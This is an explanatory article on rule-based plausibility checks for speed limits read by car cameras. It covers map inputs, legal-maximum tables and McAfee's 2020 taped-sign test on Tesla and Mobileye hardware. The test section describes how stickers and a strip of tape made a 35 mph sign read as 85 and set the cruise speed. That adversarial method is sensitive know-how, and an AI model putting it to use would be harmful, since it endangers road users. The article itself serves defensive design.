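# Rule-based plausibility checks on recognized speed limits

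## What a plausibility check on a speed limit is

Traffic sign recognition software finds road signs in camera images and reads them. Carmakers use it to show the driver the current speed limit, and some also pass the limit to the cruise control. The software sometimes gets the number wrong. In one case, researchers altered a 35 mph sign so that a Tesla's camera read it as 85. A plausibility check is a fixed rule that compares the recognized limit with what is possible or likely on that road, then accepts or rejects it. The rule doesn't use the image, so it can reject a limit of 90 km/h on a residential street however sharp the picture was.

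### From the camera image to the set speed

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built a sign recogniser for a small in-car computer, and *Beyond Benchmarks* describes it in enough detail to trace how it processes a 40 km/h sign on a city street. A detector marks every patch of the video frame that might be a sign, without deciding which sign it is, and the program drops patches too small to read. A tracker links the patches from frame to frame, so that a sign seen many times counts as one object. A neural network then sorts each patch into one of 41 sign types. Its last layer, a softmax, gives each type a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The program picks the type with the highest number and uses that number as the confidence score.

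Blur, glare and passing trucks make single frames unreliable, so the program keeps the last five results for each sign and takes the most frequent label. Once a label has appeared often enough with a high enough average score, the program locks it, and only strong contrary evidence can then change it. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, this voting raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over frame-by-frame results. But voting only removes brief errors, so if dirt or a sticker makes the 40 look like a 90 in all five frames, the program locks 90.

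A reading is the speed limit that sign recognition reports for one sign, before any check. The accepted limit is the value the car currently uses as the speed limit, after all checks. The plausibility check determines whether a reading becomes the new accepted limit. What the car does after a reading fails is a separate design decision.

This is a sensible place for the check because everything downstream uses the same number. The dashboard shows the accepted limit, and the speed warning compares the car's speed with it. The cruise control may also use it to choose its set speed, the speed it tries to hold. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, the driver can touch the speed limit sign on the screen to change the set speed to the detected limit plus any offset the driver has chosen. Mercedes-Benz's distance-keeping cruise control can also adopt the limit. Polestar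 uses the limit in an automatic speed limiter, which changes how the accelerator pedal responds when the driver exceeds the limit. In some cars, an error in the accepted limit can therefore lead to a wrong speed as well as a wrong icon.

### Why the confidence score cannot do the job

A confidence score looks like a ready-made filter: refuse every reading below some score and keep the rest. The trouble is what the score measures. Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, a 2008 paper on combining cameras with maps, write it as p(x | l), the probability of seeing image x if the sign belongs to class l. What a driver needs is P(l | x, m), the probability of class l given the image and also the map information m about the road. Bayes' rule connects them:

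P(l | x, m) ∝ p(x | l) · P(l | m)

The first factor describes how well the image fits the class, and the second how likely that class is on this road. They can be separated because the road doesn't affect how a sign of a given class looks. A 90 sign has the same digits on a motorway and in a cul-de-sac. Some classifiers output P(l | x) instead, which also reflects how common each sign is overall, but still includes nothing about this road. The classifier in Mishra and colleagues' recogniser receives a crop of the sign with a narrow margin around it, so its input shows almost none of the road.

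A plausibility check can catch errors that remain even when a recognizer's confidence scores are accurate. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis mostly concerned with medical images, treats a classifier as calibrated when its score gives the actual probability that its answer is right. Neural networks tend to score too high, and Penso notes that they are more overconfident than earlier classifiers even though they make fewer mistakes. Engineers can correct much of this overconfidence after training. Even with perfect calibration, however, ten of every thousand readings with a score of 0.99 are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ten. Information about the road can help identify some of them. For example, a rule that contains the highest lawful limit for residential streets will catch a reading of 90 on such a street.

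*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes an "uncertainty wrapper", a layer around the classifier that estimates how likely its answer is to be wrong. The wrapper can compare the vehicle's GPS coordinates with the area for which the developers intended the model. Because this tests where the model is used rather than the limit it reads, it would flag a sign reader in the wrong country but not one that misreads 40 as 90 in the right country.

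### Three old checks and four new rules

Engineers have screened sensor data with fixed rules for a long time, and the weather station is a good everyday case. Zahumenský (2004), in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, sets out what the station should do with, among other things, its air thermometer:

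- A range check flags any air temperature outside −80 to +60 °C as erroneous.
- A step check flags a one-minute value as doubtful if it differs from the previous one by more than 3 °C.
- A consistency check compares two quantities. The dew point cannot lie above the air temperature, so if it does, the station flags the data as inconsistent.

The three labels differ because the checks support different conclusions. A value outside the range is impossible. A large step is only unlikely, and Zahumenský adds that in extreme weather the station may flag correct data as suspect. A failed consistency check shows that something is wrong, but not which of the two instruments is at fault. All three distinctions also apply to speed limits, where the second "instrument" is usually a map.

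Four rules for speed limits follow from these forms. The maximum rule rejects readings above the legal maximum, the highest limit a country or state allows on a given road class. The road class is the type of road, such as motorway, rural road or residential street, and is taken from a map or inferred from the camera image. The jump rule rejects readings that differ too much from the accepted limit. The zone rule rejects readings that do not fit a built-up area or another marked zone. The geometry rule compares a reading with the curves, width or layout of the road.

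The maximum rule is a range check and the jump rule is a step check, while the zone and geometry rules test consistency with a second source. The match is imperfect because the maximum rule needs a different range for each road class, while a thermometer has one range for the whole planet. The maximum rule therefore also depends on identifying the road the car is on.

Such rules can fail in two ways. A false rejection is a correct reading that a rule rejects, like the real temperature drop in a storm. A missed error is a wrong reading that every rule accepts. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high will pass all three weather checks for years, and an 80 misread as a 60 on a motorway may also pass every check.

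### What the rules need to know

Most of the inputs come from the navigation map, and carmakers and suppliers have agreed on a format for sending them around the car. *ADASIS v2 Protocol* (Durekovic, Bracht and colleagues, 2011) specifies short messages that describe the road ahead. These messages contain nearly everything the four rules require.

| Input | Where the car gets it | Rules that use it |
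|---|---|---|
| Country and region | Country code and region code in the map messages | Maximum, zone |
| Road class | "Form of way" (freeway, single carriageway, slip road and so on) and "functional road class" | Maximum |
| Town boundary | Built-up area flag | Zone |
| Accepted limit | The car's own memory | Jump |
| Curvature and lanes | Curvature values along the path, number of lanes | Geometry |
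| Position accuracy | Position probability and position confidence | Every rule that uses the map |

Functional road class ranks roads from 1 to 6 by their importance in the routing network, not by legal category, and the ranking usually differs between map providers. A rule about legal limits would do better to start from the form of way and the country, though someone still has to write the table that assigns a limit to each pair. The region code matters where states or provinces set their own limits. The messages also include a flag for miles or kilometres per hour, which a rule must take into account because 80 is an ordinary rural limit in km/h and a very high one in mph.

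The format also distinguishes limits shown on a traffic sign from implicit ones. An implicit limit, also called a default limit, applies by law where no sign gives a number, for example inside a town. Cameras cannot read this limit; they can read at most the town sign, if there is one.

Every field can also take the value "unknown", and a separate value covers data that the map or software does not provide. The built-up area flag, for instance, can be yes, no, unknown or not available. Whoever writes a zone rule has to decide what the rule does in the last two cases.

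A maximum rule needs an accurate position, because if it looks up the wrong road, it will apply the wrong maximum. Tesla warns owners that the car can wrongly determine that it is on a controlled-access highway when it is on a nearby surface street, and vice versa. The first error would let the rule accept readings far too high for the street, while the second would make it reject correct highway limits. The ADASIS position message offers some protection because it can list up to four candidate positions, the most probable first, with a probability for each. A cautious rule could skip the check when two candidates lie on roads with different maximums.

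Timing is also a small problem, because the camera sees the sign before the car reaches the stretch of road where the limit applies. At a town entrance, for example, the car is still on a rural road when the camera reads the limit for the built-up area. Bahlmann and colleagues suggest either waiting a few seconds until the car has passed the sign or looking up the next stretch in advance. Looking ahead is harder at a fork, because it may be unclear which branch the car will take.

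### The Bosch patent of 1998

The idea dates back to at least 15 September 1998, when Bosch filed a German patent application that became US6560529 in 2003, titled *Method and device for traffic sign recognition and navigation*. The invention connects the sign reader to the navigation unit and lets data flow both ways. The inventors did this for safety, because a missed or misread sign becomes a significant danger once the combined system can intervene in the vehicle's speed control.

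The navigation unit sends the sign reader four kinds of information. The first is the current road type, such as city street, country road or Autobahn, to which it can add the maximum speed for that type. The second is a change of road, which cancels earlier speed limit signs. The third is when the car enters or leaves a town, and the fourth is which streets run parallel to the current one, so that the sign reader can ignore their signs. The patent also lists the number of lanes, the width of the roadway and sharp curves ahead as data that can be exchanged. Together, these provide the data needed for the maximum, zone and geometry rules, more than a decade before the ADASIS format put similar data into standard messages.

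The patent is vaguer about how to use this information. The clearest case in which the device rejects a reading is that of signs on a parallel street, which it blanks out. For other conflicts, the patent claims a system that compares sign data with map data, then warns the driver, updates one of the two sources, or does both, and stores the deviation for later. The patent does not state that a reading above the maximum for the road type must not reach the cruise control, although it includes both numbers and lists cruise control among the functions the system can trigger.

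### Checking a reading and choosing between sources

A plausibility check either accepts or rejects a speed limit reading, and never produces a value of its own. Much of the literature on cameras and maps instead covers procedures that choose between a camera value and a map value.

In an example from Bahlmann and colleagues, a camera captured an 80 sign with off-centre digits on a motorway, and the classifier scored 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45. The camera alone would have reported 60. The map listed 80 for this stretch, so their method gave 80 a weight of 1 and every other permitted limit a weight of 0.7. The weighted scores were 0.45 for 80 and 0.35 for 60, so the method chose 80, the correct limit. A maximum rule would not have corrected the error, because 60 is a lawful limit on a motorway.

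The same method also contains something close to a check. It gives zero weight to limits that German rules exclude for the type of road, which keeps it from confusing 40 with 90 in a city. But it then outputs the best of the remaining classes, whereas a pure check would only reject the excluded limit and leave other logic to choose which limit to accept.

A plausibility check can reject a wrong speed limit even when the camera and the map agree on it. *Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a car that has moved onto an exit lane with a limit of 50. The camera picks up an 80 sign that belongs to the main road, and the map also gives 80 because the car's estimated position is slightly off. Choosing between the two sources cannot recover the correct limit, however they are weighted. The prototype instead accepts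 only decreases while the car is on an exit lane, so it rejects the 80 and keeps the 50. To apply this rule, it detects the lane change from the lane markings. The prototype does choose between sources in another situation, adopting the map's limit when the current one has become too old and no nearby road could cause confusion.

Owners can rarely tell from the manual which of the two a car does. Tesla's *Speed Assist* page in an older Model S manual states that the car compares signs with GPS data "to determine the speed limit", which could describe either. The term "plausibility check" doesn't show which is meant either. *Plausibility check of the object recognition for driver assistance systems* (Dolgov, Michalke and colleagues, 2020), another Bosch patent, uses it for a module that compares the classifier's result with data from other vehicles or roadside equipment, then retrains the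 classifier when they disagree.

The distinction matters most when the map is out of date. Bahlmann and colleagues assume that the true limit is never higher than the one in the map, so they give higher values a weight of zero. If the authorities raise a rural limit from 70 to 80, their method will rule out the correct reading until the map is updated. A maximum rule needs only the road class from the map, which changes far less often than the limit.

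## The altered 35 mph sign and how Tesla and Mobileye responded

A Tesla read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph in tests by the security company McAfee. Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi published the results on 19 February 2020, after 18 months of research, in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) They tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, with a camera built around the EyeQ3, an image-processing chip from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. In these cars, the misread limit became the set speed.

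### From four stickers to one strip of tape

The researchers started with a webcam and a sign classifier whose internal workings they could inspect. They looked for small image changes that would make the classifier misidentify a sign, then reproduced those changes as stickers. One set made it classify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. The classifier still identified signs correctly when the researchers placed stickers randomly or covered part of a sign. They then switched to speed limit signs, because cars of the time did not respond automatically to stop signs, while some passed the speed limit to other functions.

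The researchers had no access to Mobileye's software, so they tested whether the stickers would also fool the Teslas. With four stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Model X showed a limit of 85. They removed stickers to see when the error would stop, but it persisted even with a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The four stickers came from work on a classifier, but the tape requires no such work because it simply makes the 3 look more like an 8.

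McAfee tested the Model X 125 times over four days with different sticker layouts, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). Of those runs, 43 used the single strip, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them (58%). A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that whenever the camera misread the sign, the cruise control set the wrong target speed.

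McAfee could see only the limit on the driver's display. If a rule had rejected a reading of 85 before it reached the display, the run would have looked like one in which the tape failed, so the other 18 runs could in principle include rejections. But a fixed rule produces the same result whenever the reading and the road data are the same, and 85 appeared on the display 25 times. So no rule active in those 25 runs excluded 85, and nothing between the display and the cruise control stopped it either.

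### How 85 became the set speed

Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, describes the recording that McAfee released. The car is moving slowly when an 85 appears on the instrument cluster. The driver then switches on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's distance-keeping cruise control, and the car immediately accelerates. The driver brakes at about 50 mph because McAfee did not want the car to reach 85 under test conditions. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but the video does not show that increase, and the figure is the difference between the 35 and 85 mph limits.

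The attack worked only if the driver engaged cruise control after the camera had misread the sign, and did so with a double tap of the lever. McAfee adds that this seems to work only on "the first implementation of TACC", which could mean the first version of the feature or the first time the driver engages it. Povolny wrote in an email to the news site Recode that Tesla's system was proprietary, and Ratchet+Wrench (2020) quotes him as "unable to specify exactly why the order of operations is essential".

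Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, a manual page for the older Model S with a control stalk, describes two ways to engage cruise control. Moving the stalk up or down holds the current speed. Pulling it towards the driver sets the cruising speed to the detected speed limit, unless the car is already going faster. Tesla also warns that a speed set this way may not change when the speed limit changes.

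If the 2016 software worked similarly, the double tap copied the accepted limit into the set speed. A misread sign passed while the car was already cruising would then have changed only the display. The manual page covers later software than McAfee tested, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. A set speed that doesn't update with each new sign also has a drawback, because a car that has copied 85 might not slow down for a correct 35 sign further on.

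The same page gives a maximum cruising speed of 85 mph. This is a crude fixed rule that applies equally on a motorway and in a cul-de-sac, and it still allows a set speed of 85 mph.

According to Tesla's old manual, the car also compared signs with GPS data, but it still displayed 85. The map may have had no limit for that road, or the software may have preferred the camera whenever the two disagreed. Tesla's reported responses don't explain which happened. According to the same manual, when the car can't determine a limit with certainty, it dims the sign on the display and gives no speed warnings. But the manual's example of uncertainty is a sign the car passed some time ago, not an implausible limit for the road.

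### Disclosure and Tesla's answer

McAfee told Tesla about its findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October 2019. McAfee describes this as 90 days' notice, though both companies had more than four months before publication. By McAfee's account, both were interested and grateful, and neither expressed any current plans to deal with the problem on the existing platform.

MIT Technology Review has a stronger version, in which Tesla acknowledged the findings and said that it would not fix the issues in that generation of hardware, not just that it had no plan to. Tesla did not answer the magazine's request for comment, so the magazine probably got the statement through McAfee, whose own published wording is weaker. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) notes that Tesla did not answer Bloomberg's emails either. In both versions, Tesla announced no fix for the cars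 on the road.

The age of the hardware explains only part of this. Povolny pointed out that owners cannot upgrade first-generation cars to newer hardware, and a better recognition network might well need a faster chip, but a plausibility check needs very little computing. Tesla had also added the link between the detected limit and the set speed through a software release, telling drivers they could "immediately adjust your set speed to the speed determined by Speed Assist". It could probably have added a check in the same way. Whether Tesla considered doing so is not public.

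Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable, all built between September 2014 and October 2016. From Mobileye's chip shipments, he estimates that no more than 5.7 million vehicles, from several carmakers, have an EyeQ3. The Register reported over 40 million, but McAfee uses that figure for Mobileye's camera system in general. Stumpf found no sign that anyone had repeated the test on the other makes. A car that only displays the limit would show the wrong number without accelerating.

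### Mobileye's reply

Mobileye gave reporters a fuller answer, quoted in CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. The company does not consider the tape an adversarial attack because, it argues, the altered sign can confuse a human eye. The term usually refers to an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system fail, but Mobileye evidently reserves it for changes that would not fool a person.

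McAfee's researchers had a different impression, writing that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Neither company cites a test with drivers to support its opinion. The tape gives Mobileye's view some support, since lengthening the middle bar of a 3 makes it look more like an 8.

For a plausibility check, though, it hardly matters who is right, because the check receives the same 85 whether the sign was altered deliberately or by accident. If tape can make a person see 85, dirt or a clumsy repair might do the same without an attacker. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* points out that nearly all drivers would at least consider that such a sign might be a mistake. Such a driver is performing a plausibility check, whereas the Tesla accepted 85 without a working one.

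Mobileye also said it had designed the system to support human drivers, not autonomous driving. Its statement in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* said that regulators set the fonts on traffic signs, so driver assistance systems focus on harder problems. The point about human drivers has some merit, since in McAfee's test a human both asked for the detected limit while the display showed 85 and braked. McAfee's researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and step in, and that collision avoidance might also help. Povolny called it "quite improbable" that anyone would see the attack in the wild before truly autonomous vehicles arrive.

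But the driver in that account corrects the error after the car has started to accelerate. A rule would act before the number could become a set speed. The reply also doesn't settle who should have supplied the rule. Mobileye delivered a reading, and Tesla chose to let drivers use it as a set speed. If a supplier designs for a display and a carmaker trusts its supplier, each can leave the check to the other. Tesla was better placed to add the check because it knew what the number would control.

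Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other sources, such as crowdsourced mapping, in which many cars contribute observations of the same road. Such a map could expose an incorrect reading of 85 mph if it held a speed limit for that road. However, this part of Mobileye's response to McAfee describes a future design and does not help a 2016 Model X.

McAfee reported that Mobileye had indicated that more recent versions of its camera system handle such cases. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, and the tape did not appear to fool it. The researchers describe this testing as very limited and don't say how many runs they made. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, so the car was presumably another make, and the result concerns the camera rather than Tesla's cruise control.

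Even a short test can be informative when the original error was so frequent. If the new camera, like the old one, had a 58% chance of reading 85 on each run, and the runs were independent, the probability of five in a row without the error would be 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. A handful of clean runs would therefore be good evidence that the new camera misreads this altered sign less often, but not that the error had become rare. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, McAfee would have needed about 59 clean runs in a row. A different strip of tape, designed for the new camera, might also still have caused the error.

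### Tesla's return to reading signs

After the break with Mobileye, new Teslas did not read speed limit signs for several years. In *How Speed Assist Works*, from a 2017 Model S manual, Tesla repeats the description of signs and GPS data but adds that the cameras cannot detect speed limit signs "at this time". Tesla put the same note in a Model 3 manual and promised the function for a future update. Until then, these cars took the limit from map data, so tape on a sign could not affect them.

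Tesla began to release that update on 29 August 2020, six months after McAfee's publication. According to the release notes for version 2020.36, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla releases new software update to visually detect speed limit signs* (2020), the cameras now detected signs to improve speed limit data "on local roads". The car displayed the detected limit and used it for the speed warning, and drivers could still tap to adopt it as the set speed. Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* lists the function for cars with Hardware 3, a computer Tesla developed itself. Signs could therefore influence the set speed again, now through a different camera system and still only after the driver acted.

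The release notes do not mention a check on the detected value. One owner looked for a pattern during a long work trip and reported the results in a forum thread, *speed limit sign recognition 2020.36*. On interstate highways, the display did not show signs that disagreed with the map data. On the owner's street, the car started with a limit of 35 and corrected it when it reached the sign.

The owner's experience on the interstates is consistent with a rule that rejects readings that conflict with the map, but it is equally consistent with the owner's own explanation, that Tesla had not enabled the function on highways. The experience on the home street suggests that the camera could override the earlier value on a local road, where 35 mph signs are usually found. These are one person's impressions of an early version.

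In its later manuals, Tesla writes more about uncertainty but describes no plausibility rule. As of August 2026, it tells Model Y owners that the touchscreen may show no speed limit if the car cannot determine one or is uncertain about it. Tesla does not explain what makes the car uncertain, so a plausibility rule could be part of the reason. On the same page, it lists known causes of error, including bad weather, blocked cameras, outdated maps and signs in unusual formats. It does not list altered signs, but it warns that the list is incomplete.

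In Europe the car marks some limits with a symbol that Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* explains only as "an assumed speed limit", without giving the reasons for the assumption. The page also describes conditional limits, such as those for certain times or weather, which the car takes from map data and shows below the main limit. Both features help a driver judge how far to trust the displayed limit, but neither rejects a reading.

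Tesla has published at least one fixed rule that links the detected limit to the car's speed. According to a Model S manual, Autosteer, the function that steers within the lane, slows the car and caps the set speed at 45 mph when it cannot detect a speed limit. The cap would not apply if the car misread a sign as 85 mph, because it would still have detected a limit.

### Mobileye's camera-only speed assistance

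In July 2023, in contrast to its earlier remarks about maps, Mobileye (2023) introduced an Intelligent Speed Assist system that uses only cameras, without third-party maps or GPS data. European Union rules require this type of speed limit assistance in new cars. The company had certification for all 27 EU countries as well as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and expected the first production cars with the system from the last quarter of 2023. Carmakers already using its EyeQ4 or EyeQ6 chips could add the system through software, but Mobileye did not list the EyeQ3 among these chips.

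Mobileye's earlier position on maps concerned autonomous vehicles, while this product assists a driver, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the company now advertised the absence of maps as a strength and said its system outperformed map-based alternatives. Six independent laboratories in five countries had confirmed that the system met or exceeded the EU's requirements. Mobileye mentions difficult weather, poor light, electronic signs and thousands of national sign variants among the demands of those requirements, but does not mention altered signs.

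Several of the new functions could prevent wrong speed limits. One determines whether a sign applies to a particular lane, which should help with signs for an exit. Another reads the town name signs common in Europe. Mobileye also searches its archive of driving footage for examples of rare signs and uses them to improve the system. It can load the "signature" of a new sign into cars already on the road.

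The function closest to a plausibility check is a road-type classifier, which recognises the type of road from cues in the scene. Mobileye says it is meant to find the right speed when signs are missing. The same information could help reject a sign that doesn't suit the road, but Mobileye does not describe that use in its announcement. This information would also come from the same camera as the sign reading, so fog or a dirty windscreen could spoil both.

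### Better recognition or a rule

Mobileye's 2020 replies and 2023 announcement do not mention a rule that rejects implausible speed limits, and neither do Tesla's 2020 release notes or the manuals described here. The public record therefore does not show whether newer cameras resist the tape through better recognition, rules or both. A company may have such a rule without disclosing it, since carmakers seldom explain their software in this much detail.

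Repeating McAfee's experiment would not settle whether a car checks recognised limits against a rule. If the car passes the taped sign without displaying 85, its camera may have recognised the 3, or a rule may have discarded the 85 afterwards. A genuine 85 mph sign beside an ordinary street on a closed test site would reveal more, because a car that read it correctly and had no rule would accept the 85. If the car accepted the same sign on a motorway but repeatedly rejected it on the street, something other than the sign's image must have caused the difference.

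## Rejecting limits above the legal maximum for the road

The simplest check on a recognised limit is a vocabulary test, which rejects any number that road authorities never post. It needs no information about the road. American speed limits are multiples of 5 mph and the highest is 85, so a list of 17 values covers them all. The limits in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1298* (2025), which revised that state's limits, are all on this list, from 20 mph near schools to 80 on interstates.

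European carmakers can use the catalogue of each country's signs in the EU's rules on speed assistance for this check. The German text, the Council of the European Union's *Anhang der Delegierten Verordnung der Kommission* (2021), lists Belgian signs from 30 to 120 km/h in steps of ten and Bulgarian signs from 20 to 130. A reading of 130 would fail in Belgium and pass in Bulgaria. The Bulgarian motorway sign shows no number but stands for a limit of 140, which is higher than any number on a Bulgarian sign. The check should therefore apply only to numbers the camera has read. Otherwise, the car would reject the correct limit on every Bulgarian motorway.

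In the United States the test mostly catches small errors. Suppose a program reads each digit of a 35 separately and gets one wrong. A wrong second digit gives a number from 30 to 39, and the test rejects all of these except 30, but none of these errors exceeds 5 mph. A wrong first digit still leaves a multiple of 5, so the test rejects only 95 and passes even 85. Many classifiers choose from a fixed set of signs and could never output 37, so the test is useful for them mainly when the car enters a country with a different list.

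### The formula and how to fill in its table

The maximum rule compares the reading with a ceiling for the particular road:

Reject r if r > M(j, c)

Here r is the reading, j is the jurisdiction (a country or state), c is the road class, and M is the legal maximum for that jurisdiction and road class. The rule rejects only readings above M, so a reading equal to M passes, and so does a 70 misread as 30 on a motorway.

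Filling in M starts with the statutes, because summaries tend to omit clauses. A Bundestag research note gives Germany's limit outside towns as 100 km/h for cars, with no limit on motorways and other physically divided roads. The regulation, as given in Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2022), also exempts roads with at least two marked lanes in each direction from the 100 km/h limit. A table based on the note would set a maximum of 100 km/h on such roads and reject a genuine 120 sign.

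The easiest mistake is to copy default limits into M, because official tables usually list those. M is the highest limit a sign may show, which can be above the default. The UK government's *Speed limits* gives 20 mph as the limit in built-up areas in Wales "unless there are signs showing otherwise". If M were 20 there, the car would reject every genuine 30 sign on a Welsh street.

The check then has to translate legal road categories into map road classes, and the two rarely match. North Dakota has separate limits for gravel roads, paved two-lane roads, divided multilane highways and access-controlled interstates, so an exact match requires the map to record the road surface. California has a lower maximum for two-lane undivided highways and excludes passing lanes from the lane count (*Vehicle Code section 22349*, Public.Law's online copy of the statute), so a map that counts every lane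 could put a road with a passing lane in the wrong category. Where one map class covers several legal categories, M should be the highest of their maximums. This makes the rule looser, but it avoids rejecting lawful signs just because the map is coarse.

The governments of Germany, Austria and Switzerland have looked at turning all traffic law into code. In the project's report, *lex2vehicle*, Grundei, Schönböck and colleagues (2022) found considerable differences between national rules, even though the rules are based on a common international convention, and proposed a ten-year plan. A table of legal maximums is far smaller, perhaps a few hundred numbers for Europe and North America, but compiling it requires the same kind of legal reading.

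It is safer to store M in the unit used on the signs, so that readings need no conversion. Witham Third IDB's *Speed limits* (2021), a copy of the British limits on a drainage board's website, converts 70 mph to 112 km/h, but the exact figure is 112.65. A program that stored M as 112 km/h and converted each reading exactly would reject every genuine 70 mph sign.

Each entry also needs a start date. North Dakota raised its interstate maximum from 75 to 80 mph on Friday, 1 August 2025. Gall (2025) reported in *North Dakota Drivers* that drivers should not expect new signs before the Monday, and CDLLife's *North Dakota interstate speed limit increase in effect as of August 1* reported that the state planned to spend two weeks changing them. Updating the entry early would have done little harm, since it would only have loosened the check by 5 mph for a few days, whereas updating it late would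 have made the car reject each new 80 mph sign.

Regulation partly determines how late an update can be. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), manufacturers must offer updates to map-based data for speed assistance at least once a year, free for the first seven years. They must keep the system reliable for 14 years but may charge for updates in the last seven. If a country raised its maximum just after an annual update, the car could reject correct readings for most of a year. If the owner declined to pay for later updates, the problem could last indefinitely.

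### Current limits in five jurisdictions

The table shows the general limit for cars and any higher limit the law lets the authorities set after an engineering study. The German figures come from the regulation and the Bundestag's note. The British figures come from the government page and the drainage board's copy, whose limits of 60 and 70 mph still matched Carbuyer's *What is the national speed limit* in May 2026. The Texas figures come from LegalFix's *Section 545.352. Prima Facie Speed Limits* (2019) and Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 545.353*. The California figures come from section 22349 and Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22356*, and the North Dakota figures come from the 2025 bill.

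| Jurisdiction | Town street | Undivided road outside towns | Divided road | Motorway or interstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (km/h) | 50 | 100; none with two marked lanes each way | None | None |
| United Kingdom (mph) | 30; 20 in Wales | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Texas (mph) | 30 | 70; 75 after a study | 70; 75 after a study | 70; up to 85 after a study |
| California (mph) | 55; 65 after a study | 55; 65 after a study | 65; 70 after a study | 65; 70 after a study |
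| North Dakota (mph) | 25 | 55; 65 if posted | 70 | 80 |

Most of the town figures are defaults and cannot be used directly in M. California's 55 mph can, because it is the statutory maximum for two-lane undivided roads both in and outside towns. For the other four, whoever compiles the table needs to find the highest limit local authorities may set, which is often in a different section of the law. Texas, for example, has in the past capped limits set by cities and counties at 60 mph.

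The Texas row also involves some interpretation. The statute allows 85 mph on any part of the state highway system designed for at least that speed, and it doesn't mention motorways. The table puts the 85 only in the last column because it seems safe to assume that the state will not build an ordinary two-lane road for that speed.

### Working the 85 mph reading through the table

McAfee's strip of tape caused a 35 mph sign to be read as 85 mph, which is a limit used on American roads. A single nationwide maximum would not reject that reading either. Avelar notes in *Speed*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that a 41-mile stretch of Texas State Highway 130 has a limit of 85 mph. A nationwide cap therefore has to be at least 85, which lets the altered sign pass. A cap of 80 would reject the altered sign, but it would also reject every genuine speed limit sign on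 that stretch.

A separate cap for each state works much better. Avelar counts 21 states with a top limit of 70 mph, 11 with 75 and eight with 80. The remaining states, apart from Texas, have lower top limits. Outside Texas, a car can therefore reject 85 on any road by checking it against the state's highest limit, without identifying the road class. Satellite positioning can determine which state the car is in almost everywhere.

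In Texas, whether the rule accepts a reading of 85 mph depends on the road class. The Texas Transportation Commission can set limits above 75 mph only on state highways that meet the statute's conditions, and an ordinary street is not one of them. M for such a street might be 60, or 75 if the table's author used the general ceiling for state highways, and the rule rejects 85 in both cases. On the main lanes of Highway 130, the rule correctly accepts 85, but it would also accept a 65 misread as 85.

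As expected, a cap by state and road class works where a single national cap fails. For this reading, nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing the state. Road class matters more for less extreme errors. In North Dakota, a 25 misread as 75 on a residential street would pass a statewide cap of 80, and only a lower maximum for residential streets would reject it.

### Roads without a limit and limits with exceptions

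German motorways, where the country's cars go fastest, have no M to compare with, so the rule passes every reading. The table should store this as an explicit "no limit", because a zero would make the rule reject everything and a blank would look like missing data. The only ceiling then comes from the vocabulary test, and it is the highest number on the country's signs. In the catalogue entries for Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechia and Denmark, that number is 120 or 130. Such a ceiling would stop a reading of 180, but not a misreading that produces a normal motorway limit.

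When a statute allows higher limits based on an engineering study, its general figure is not the true maximum. If the law caps these higher limits, the check can use that cap as M, which in California means 70 mph rather than 65 on major highways. The car would then accept a false reading of 70 on a highway where the limit is 65, but the error would be only 5 mph.

Some laws set no ceiling. In North Dakota, the director of transportation may change the maximum limits on state highways after an engineering investigation and a public hearing, and the statute does not restrict this to reductions. Austria's traffic law, as published by JUSLINE, sets limits of 50 km/h in towns, 130 km/h on motorways and 100 km/h on other rural roads, unless the authority permits a higher speed. For such places, M has to come from the orders in force, so the author of the table must check them as well as the statute.

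Another solution is to list exceptional stretches of road. The Texas statute allows 80 mph on parts of Interstates 10 and 20 in ten named counties, so the table could set 75 mph as the normal motorway maximum and list those stretches and Highway 130 as exceptions. That clause alone isn't enough to compile the list, because a separate clause permits any limit up to 85 mph on suitably designed state highways. An 80 mph sign can therefore be lawful outside the ten counties.

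### Cars near borders

Neighbouring jurisdictions can have different maximums. According to Motor1, Minnesota's limit was still 70 mph when North Dakota chose 80. If a car enters North Dakota while its software still applies Minnesota's maximum, it will reject a correct reading of 80. Interstate 94 crosses the border at Fargo, where limits are lower, so the software probably has several miles to detect the crossing before the first 80 sign. Other roads may have a high limit right at the border.

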